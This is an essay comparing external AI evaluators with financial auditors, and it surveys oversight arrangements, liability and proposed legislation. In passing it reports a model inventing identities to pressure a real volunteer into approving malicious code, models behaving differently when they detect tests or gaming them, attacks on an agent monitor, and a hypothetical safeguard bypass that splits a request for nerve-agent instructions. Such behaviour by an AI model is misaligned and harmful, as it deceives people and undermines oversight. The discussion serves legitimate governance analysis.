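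Auditors use written confirmations in nearly the opposite way. Managers who refuse to sign their letter to the auditor cannot get a clean opinion. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's remark in writing, the remark stays out of the report, and the harm to the company depends on how much readers mind.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities, within the limits of that run and the access OpenAI agreed to. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had already spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

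Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz is right that this looks like contract work. It may do more for safety than another public report would, but it makes Goodfire a consultant, so outsiders should not count its presence as an independent check on OpenAI.

### Government institutes

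Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't rely on the developers it evaluates for money. It belongs to the government's technology department and answers to ministers, and through them to Parliament. But it is not a regulator. It tests models before release with developers' agreement, and it cannot block a release. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also started with voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024.

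Publicly funded evaluators can still have conflicts of interest. On the day in February 2025 that the British government renamed the institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A government that wants a developer's investment and products has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Still, staff at a publicly funded institute do not lose their salaries if one developer stops cooperating.

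Evaluators' own tests can also put strangers at risk. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of the British institute's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer into approving malicious code for a software project. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The volunteer was a non-client who had no agreement with either the institute or Anthropic.

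### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent committee of directors oversee the results. The Accord had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December.

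| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

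The promises are voluntary, and no deadline requires an auditor to finish anything. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, pointed to a larger gap a month before the deadlines came out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report.

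Schellman sells AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, much as Colonel Carter's members gained from compulsory audits. But Desai is right about the gap, since one company could meet the December deadline by giving a team of experts six months of inside access, and another could meet it by paying a consultancy to confirm that the company has a written safety policy.

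Some professional standards are beginning to appear. Desai notes that the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, now offers an examination of a company's data controls combined with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This could help a business choose an AI supplier, but it was not designed to find out whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the Accord. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but Meta refused to. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons.

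With two exceptions, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed. It can also skip them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

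The second exception, for developers that cannot find an evaluator, was sensible while evaluators were scarce, but a developer may also fail to find one because it offers unattractive terms. The Code does not stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators.

The EU arrangement's main advantage over the American ones is that a public authority reads the reports. A developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why it used none. The AI Office can ask questions and can fine developers that break the Act. The public may get only a summary. METR says it gives the AI Office technical help, so one of the few organisations able to evaluate developers also advises the authority that oversees them.

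### The arrangements compared

| | Who appoints? | Who pays? | What standard applies? | Who may edit the report? | Who receives it? | Who can sue over careless work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a US public company | The audit committee | The company | PCAOB standards | The auditor | Directors, shareholders and the public | The company, known users in many states and buyers of new shares |
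| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | METR's own methods | METR, but Anthropic can redact | The public | Outsiders have no clear claim |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard | A matter for the two companies | Anthropic, with no rule on what the public must see | Anthropic, under its contract |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Apollo's own methods | Apollo, but OpenAI can seek redactions and decline to confirm interviews | The public | Outsiders have no clear claim |
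| UK AI Security Institute | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | The institute's own methods | The institute, within its agreements with developers | The government and the developer, and sometimes the public | Outsiders have no clear claim |
| Evaluator under the EU Code | The developer | Usually the developer | The Code's general requirements | The evaluator, within its duties of confidentiality | The AI Office | The Code creates no right to sue |
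| Auditor under the Accord | The developer | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | The board committee oversees the findings | The Accord creates no right to sue |

An auditor's client also appoints and pays it, so most evaluators are no less independent than auditors in those two columns, and METR is more independent because it refuses fees. The larger differences are in the other columns. An auditor follows standards it did not write, controls its own opinion and can owe damages to some of the people who rely on it. Someone injured by a badly evaluated model could try suing the evaluator under section 324A, the American rule on carelessness in services that protect third parties, but no evaluator's contract settles whether the evaluator would owe them damages.

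### Is METR independent enough?

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared evaluators who work inside AI developers to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and named METR as an example. The blogger SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and answered the title's question with "No."

Gyges first objected to friendships between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR disclosed another conflict in the November report. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's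 work. American audit rules address the temptation of a job with a client through the one-year cooling-off period.

The objection about money is weaker. Free tokens are valuable, but METR uses them for research and cannot spend them on salaries. Gyges also traced some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The money came through a $10 million grant from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended it for METR. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That makes it less dependent on any one grant, though who gave the money also matters.

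METR's small size limits what it can examine. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people can examine one question, such as the speed of research, in eleven weeks, but they cannot monitor everything the company does, as bank supervisors try to do with a bank.

METR's published reviews are the best reply to Gyges. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since. In November it criticised the August report too, and told readers how much Anthropic had removed. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic is unlikely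 to have published these criticisms, but friendship and dependence could still have softened METR's judgements in ways nobody can see.

Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A public company can also replace its auditor, but it must hire another one and disclose any recent disagreement with the old one. No rule would require Anthropic to explain why it had asked METR to leave.

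## What would a public watchdog duty require of AI evaluators?

A public watchdog duty would require an AI evaluator to report honestly what it tested, what it found and what it could not check, and to report any urgent danger to someone who can stop it. It could not yet require the evaluator to certify that a model is safe, because there is no agreed way to establish that.

### How evaluating AI differs from a financial audit

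An auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that others wrote. An evaluator has no comparable standard for deciding whether a model might escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. The lack of a standard weakens part of the duty. An evaluator cannot honestly give a clean opinion if "clean" has no settled meaning, and a victim would struggle to prove that a test was careless when experts disagree about what a careful test involves. But the evaluator can still describe its methods and results truthfully.

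Models also change quickly. The pump maker's balance sheet describes its finances on 31 December, and later events don't affect whether it was accurate for that day. But people use an evaluation to predict what a model will do next month, and by then the developer may have retrained it or given it new tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those change.

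Some models behave differently when they detect a test, unlike the physical inventory an auditor checks. The breast implant maker PIP similarly hid its industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. An evaluator therefore has to make its tests resemble ordinary use and disclose any sign that the model recognised them. If the signs are strong, the evaluator should disclaim an opinion, as an auditor does when a client blocks the work.

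Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The large audit firm with 200 other clients could lose the pump maker without much harm, but an evaluator with five equally important clients would lose a fifth of its income, or of its access to models, by offending one of them. If the other four prefer lenient evaluators, a reputation for toughness could lead it to lose even more. The evaluator's duty is no weaker, but concern for its reputation gives it less reason to fulfill that duty. Rules about who appoints and pays the evaluator therefore matter even more than they do in auditing.

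Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. An evaluator that finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can keep the prompt secret and still tell the public that it works and how often. Someone outside the developer also needs to see the withheld details. Evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' private information especially poorly.

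Finally, most victims of a chemical attack would never have read an evaluator's report, so the evaluator's duty to them rests on their vulnerability rather than on an invitation to rely on the report. An auditor writes for readers who can act on the report themselves. People who will never see the report need someone else to act for them, usually a public authority, so the evaluator must tell that party instead of only publishing a warning.

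### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing AI developers is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and developers' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a test only because training taught it to game the test.

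An evaluator's overall verdict would therefore depend heavily on personal judgement, and outsiders could not tell good judgement from bad. Cotra wants evaluators to work like scientists instead, investigating the main questions about risk and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves.

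Cotra expects publication to help in other ways. Developers could learn each other's safety methods, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from moving fast than developers' employees do, could help write safety standards. Publication would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to developers.

Brundage and colleagues reply that openness alone is not enough for justified trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. To address this, other industries let independent auditors examine the confidential information and publish their conclusions. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its prompts and code.

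The case for publication is stronger for some evidence than for others. If a developer reveals how it trains its models to behave well, its competitors can make their models safer. But the shared knowledge that Cotra counts as a benefit would be harmful if the developer revealed how it doubled the speed of its research, because competitors could then speed up too. Anthropic gave that risk as the reason for its redactions to METR's November report, and the redactions left readers in the position Cotra wants to avoid.

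Redwood Research, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, suggests having publicly named outside experts with no conflicts of interest check a company's redactions. These experts would say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they removed key evidence about risk. METR already does part of this at Anthropic. Several reviewers from different institutions would be more convincing than one, because they are less likely to all have the same friends or funders.

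An auditor can publish a short opinion in fixed wording because readers can look up the standards behind it. Until evaluators have such standards, they need to publish long reports that show their reasoning, as Cotra argues, even with some of the evidence missing.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues think auditing can start now if auditors say how much confidence each audit deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels.

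| Level | What it offers | When |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. | Now, for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a still fuller examination of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
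| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 would promise more than a financial audit does, since even a proper audit can miss a fraud.

The levels could narrow the expectation gap, because readers would know how hard the auditor had looked. They could also widen it if a developer advertised its model as "independently audited" without saying that the audit was at the lowest level. Requiring developers to state the level whenever they mention the audit would help.

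Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

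The full report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Outsiders might get a summary or redacted version. This protects secrets, but if no regulator receives the report, the company would know more than anyone the auditor is supposed to protect.

### Why not make evaluators pay for every disaster?

Coffee and Partnoy wanted auditors to pay for their clients' frauds even if the auditors had been careful. This kind of strict liability looks attractive for AI, because a court would not have to decide what a careful test involves. A developer and its evaluator also could not agree to waive the evaluator's liability, since the claims would belong to other people.

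Langenbucher concludes that copying strict liability from financial markets would be a mistake. Financial auditors work in a rule-bound field, whereas AI is in "a state in flux". Even in finance, auditors can't always prevent harm at the lowest cost, because accounting rules leave many judgements to managers. This is even more true of AI evaluators, since the developer trains the model and chooses its safeguards.

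Governments have also avoided strict liability after major accounting scandals. After Wirecard, Germany raised the caps on what a careless auditor can owe the company that hired it, and removed them for gross negligence, but it gave investors no new right to sue. The United States responded to Enron mainly by changing how it supervised auditors.

The proposed formulas would work badly for AI evaluators too. Coffee would cap an auditor's liability at about ten times its annual revenue from the client. If an evaluator charged a developer $3 million and a disaster did $1 billion of damage, the evaluator would owe at most $30 million, or 3 per cent of the damage. METR, which took no fee from Anthropic, would owe nothing. Under Partnoy's plan, with a minimum rate of 1 per cent, an evaluator would owe $10 million if the developer paid victims $1 billion. That could bankrupt a small non-profit while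 doing little for the victims, and careful organisations might refuse to examine the riskiest models.

Langenbucher would rather control evaluators in advance, through accreditation and independence rules modelled on the EU's system of notified bodies. Evaluators would disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and issue a compact certificate or score for each case. Their clients would set up something like an audit committee, whose members could translate between different kinds of expertise.

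This suits one of Langenbucher's examples, a bank that wants to know whether its lending model discriminates, because the law already defines discrimination. It suits catastrophic risks less well, because a compact score hides the evidence that Cotra thinks outsiders need. The record of notified bodies is also a reason for caution. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it approved PIP's quality controls, and Langenbucher considers TÜV, the group of inspection firms to which it belongs, a highly likely candidate to certify AI in Germany.

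### A private board or public auditors?

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) starts from the lack of standards. He argues that a federal AI regulator would answer to the White House because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left only the Federal Reserve outside the president's control. He proposes a written standard for developers, with auditors checking whether each developer has met it.

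His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. Accountants' professional bodies founded its predecessor in London in 1973 and ran it for decades. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its other decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

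Accountants took 28 years to move from a members' club to an independent board. AI companies could set up such a board much sooner, but they would lack the knowledge that accountants had. Accountants knew how to count inventory before they agreed on how to value it, whereas nobody knows how to measure whether a model would seize control if it could. A new board could begin with things an auditor can already check, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, secured its model's weights and recorded its safety incidents.

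A private standard also needs someone to enforce it. Companies follow accounting standards because governments require them to, and Gadinis himself says the SEC now answers to the president. The board would reduce politicians' influence over the content of the rules, but politicians would still decide whether anyone had to follow them.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that examine a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Public staff could handle information too dangerous to publish and would not depend on developers' fees. But a large jurisdiction such as the United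 States might need hundreds of such staff, and Gadinis's worry about political control applies directly to them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is a bill that Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session on the bill in September, with new language on containing AI after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports the independent audits that Obernolte's bill would require (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that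 would require independent audits of AI models*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit, and very large ones to undergo a second kind of examination as well.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending over three years |
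| Who examines them | A competent outsider of the developer's choice | A government-licensed verifier of the developer's choice |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and a Commerce Department official, at the same time |

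Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time improves on current contracts, because the developer cannot soften it before the government reads it. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days, and officials who thought the redactions went too far could ask for a review. The lead verifier would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, and the report would have to describe any limits on access.

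The bill deals with the lack of standards by having each verifier propose its own tests when it applies for a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every part of the verifier's plan adequate. This lets methods improve, but two verifiers could examine similar models differently, so their verdicts would be hard to compare.

Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which goes beyond a watchdog's job. The pump maker's auditor checks the company's accounts and does not decide whether the world needs its pumps. Suppose a verifier estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model causes an attack killing 10,000 people, which is an average of ten deaths. No test can show whether faster medical research is worth ten deaths, and a private firm has no special authority to decide.

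Under the bill, the developer would still choose its verifier, although random assignment was part of the reform that worked well in Gujarat. The bill would require the Under Secretary to write rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest, and Congress's investigative office would report on their independence every year. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that developers make as they work.

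A verifier could lose its licence without having been careless. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This resembles strict liability, with the licence at stake instead of money. It gives verifiers a strong reason to look hard for weaknesses, and also a reason to list every one they can imagine.

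Victims, however, could recover almost nothing in damages from a careless verifier. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. If a verifier recorded dangerous answers as refusals because of a fault in its software, people injured in the resulting attack could not recover damages from the verifier.

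Small non-profits may not do the work without some protection. But Brundage and colleagues wanted to protect auditors without leaving a gap in liability, and this immunity leaves a large one. Read literally, it covers only disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A verifier could therefore be sued over an attack that seriously injured 40 people but not over one that seriously injured 4,000.

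The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the aim as preventing "a patchwork of state regulations". The targeted laws include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). One national rule would be simpler for developers, but if Congress chose a poor design for verification, states could not try a better one.

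### Two days before release

Suppose an evaluator discovers a way around a model's safeguards 48 hours before its planned release. A tester with no training in chemistry splits a request into innocent-looking parts and, in 12 of 40 attempts, obtains what look like usable instructions for a nerve agent. The developer replies that the instructions contain errors and would not work in a laboratory. Both sides may be sincere, and nobody can safely settle the question before the release.

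| | Private contract | Reporting rule like section 10A | Public inspector with power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The evaluator tells the developer. | The evaluator tells managers and directors, who refuse to delay. | The inspector hears the developer's side and orders a delay. |
| Wednesday | The developer decides what to do. | The company has until the end of the day to notify the authority. | A second team repeats the test. |
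| Thursday | The model comes out. | The model comes out. If the company has stayed silent, the evaluator has until the end of the day to report. | The model waits. |
| When the public learns | In a later report, if the contract allows one | Perhaps never, if the reports are confidential | When the inspector publishes the order |

Under a private contract, the evaluator can argue, threaten to leave or publish its disagreement later, but it cannot delay the release and may not be free to warn the government. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant inside access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would give the developer some reason for caution, but a developer that reasonably and honestly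 believed the instructions were useless could say so without breaking the law.

A direct copy of section 10A would be too slow, even if the directors took only hours to refuse to act. They could also hire a chemist to study the instructions, release the model in the meantime and claim to be taking timely action. A report would not stop the release either. Auditors have leverage mainly because a public company needs their opinion, but no American law requires a developer to get an evaluator's opinion before releasing a model. If one did, a single private organisation could delay a product worth billions of dollars over a disputed test, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

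A better reporting rule would set deadlines in hours instead of business days. It would let the evaluator go straight to the authority when the danger was imminent, as the international accountants' code lets accountants do. The developer would have to delay the release until the authority responded, but for no more than a few days, so that a slow official could not block it indefinitely.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce "as soon as practicable", and within 72 hours at most. If the verifier reached that conclusion at once, its deadline would be 9 a.m. on Friday, a day after the release, though a conscientious verifier would call on Tuesday. But the duty to refer begins only when the verifier has determined that the danger is real and imminent, and it might not have done so while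 still arguing with the developer. Congress could fix this by requiring a referral as soon as the verifier had reasonable grounds for concern, since the Secretary would make the final decision anyway.

The Secretary could then suspend the release immediately, without hearing the developer first if there was no time. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary made it final. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking the order could cost the developer $10 million a day. An order that came on Friday would still be useful if the model ran only on the developer's servers, because the developer could switch it off, but nobody could recall copies of weights published on Thursday.

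A public inspector could act fastest, because the people who found the danger would work for the body that could delay the release. The UK AI Security Institute cannot delay a release. An inspector might delay releases too readily, because the public would blame it for an attack but give it little credit for a useful model that came out on time. A minister who wanted the developer's investment might instead press it to allow releases too readily. If the inspector had to publish its reasons for every decision to delay or allow a disputed release, leaving out the dangerous details, outsiders would be more likely to notice either mistake.
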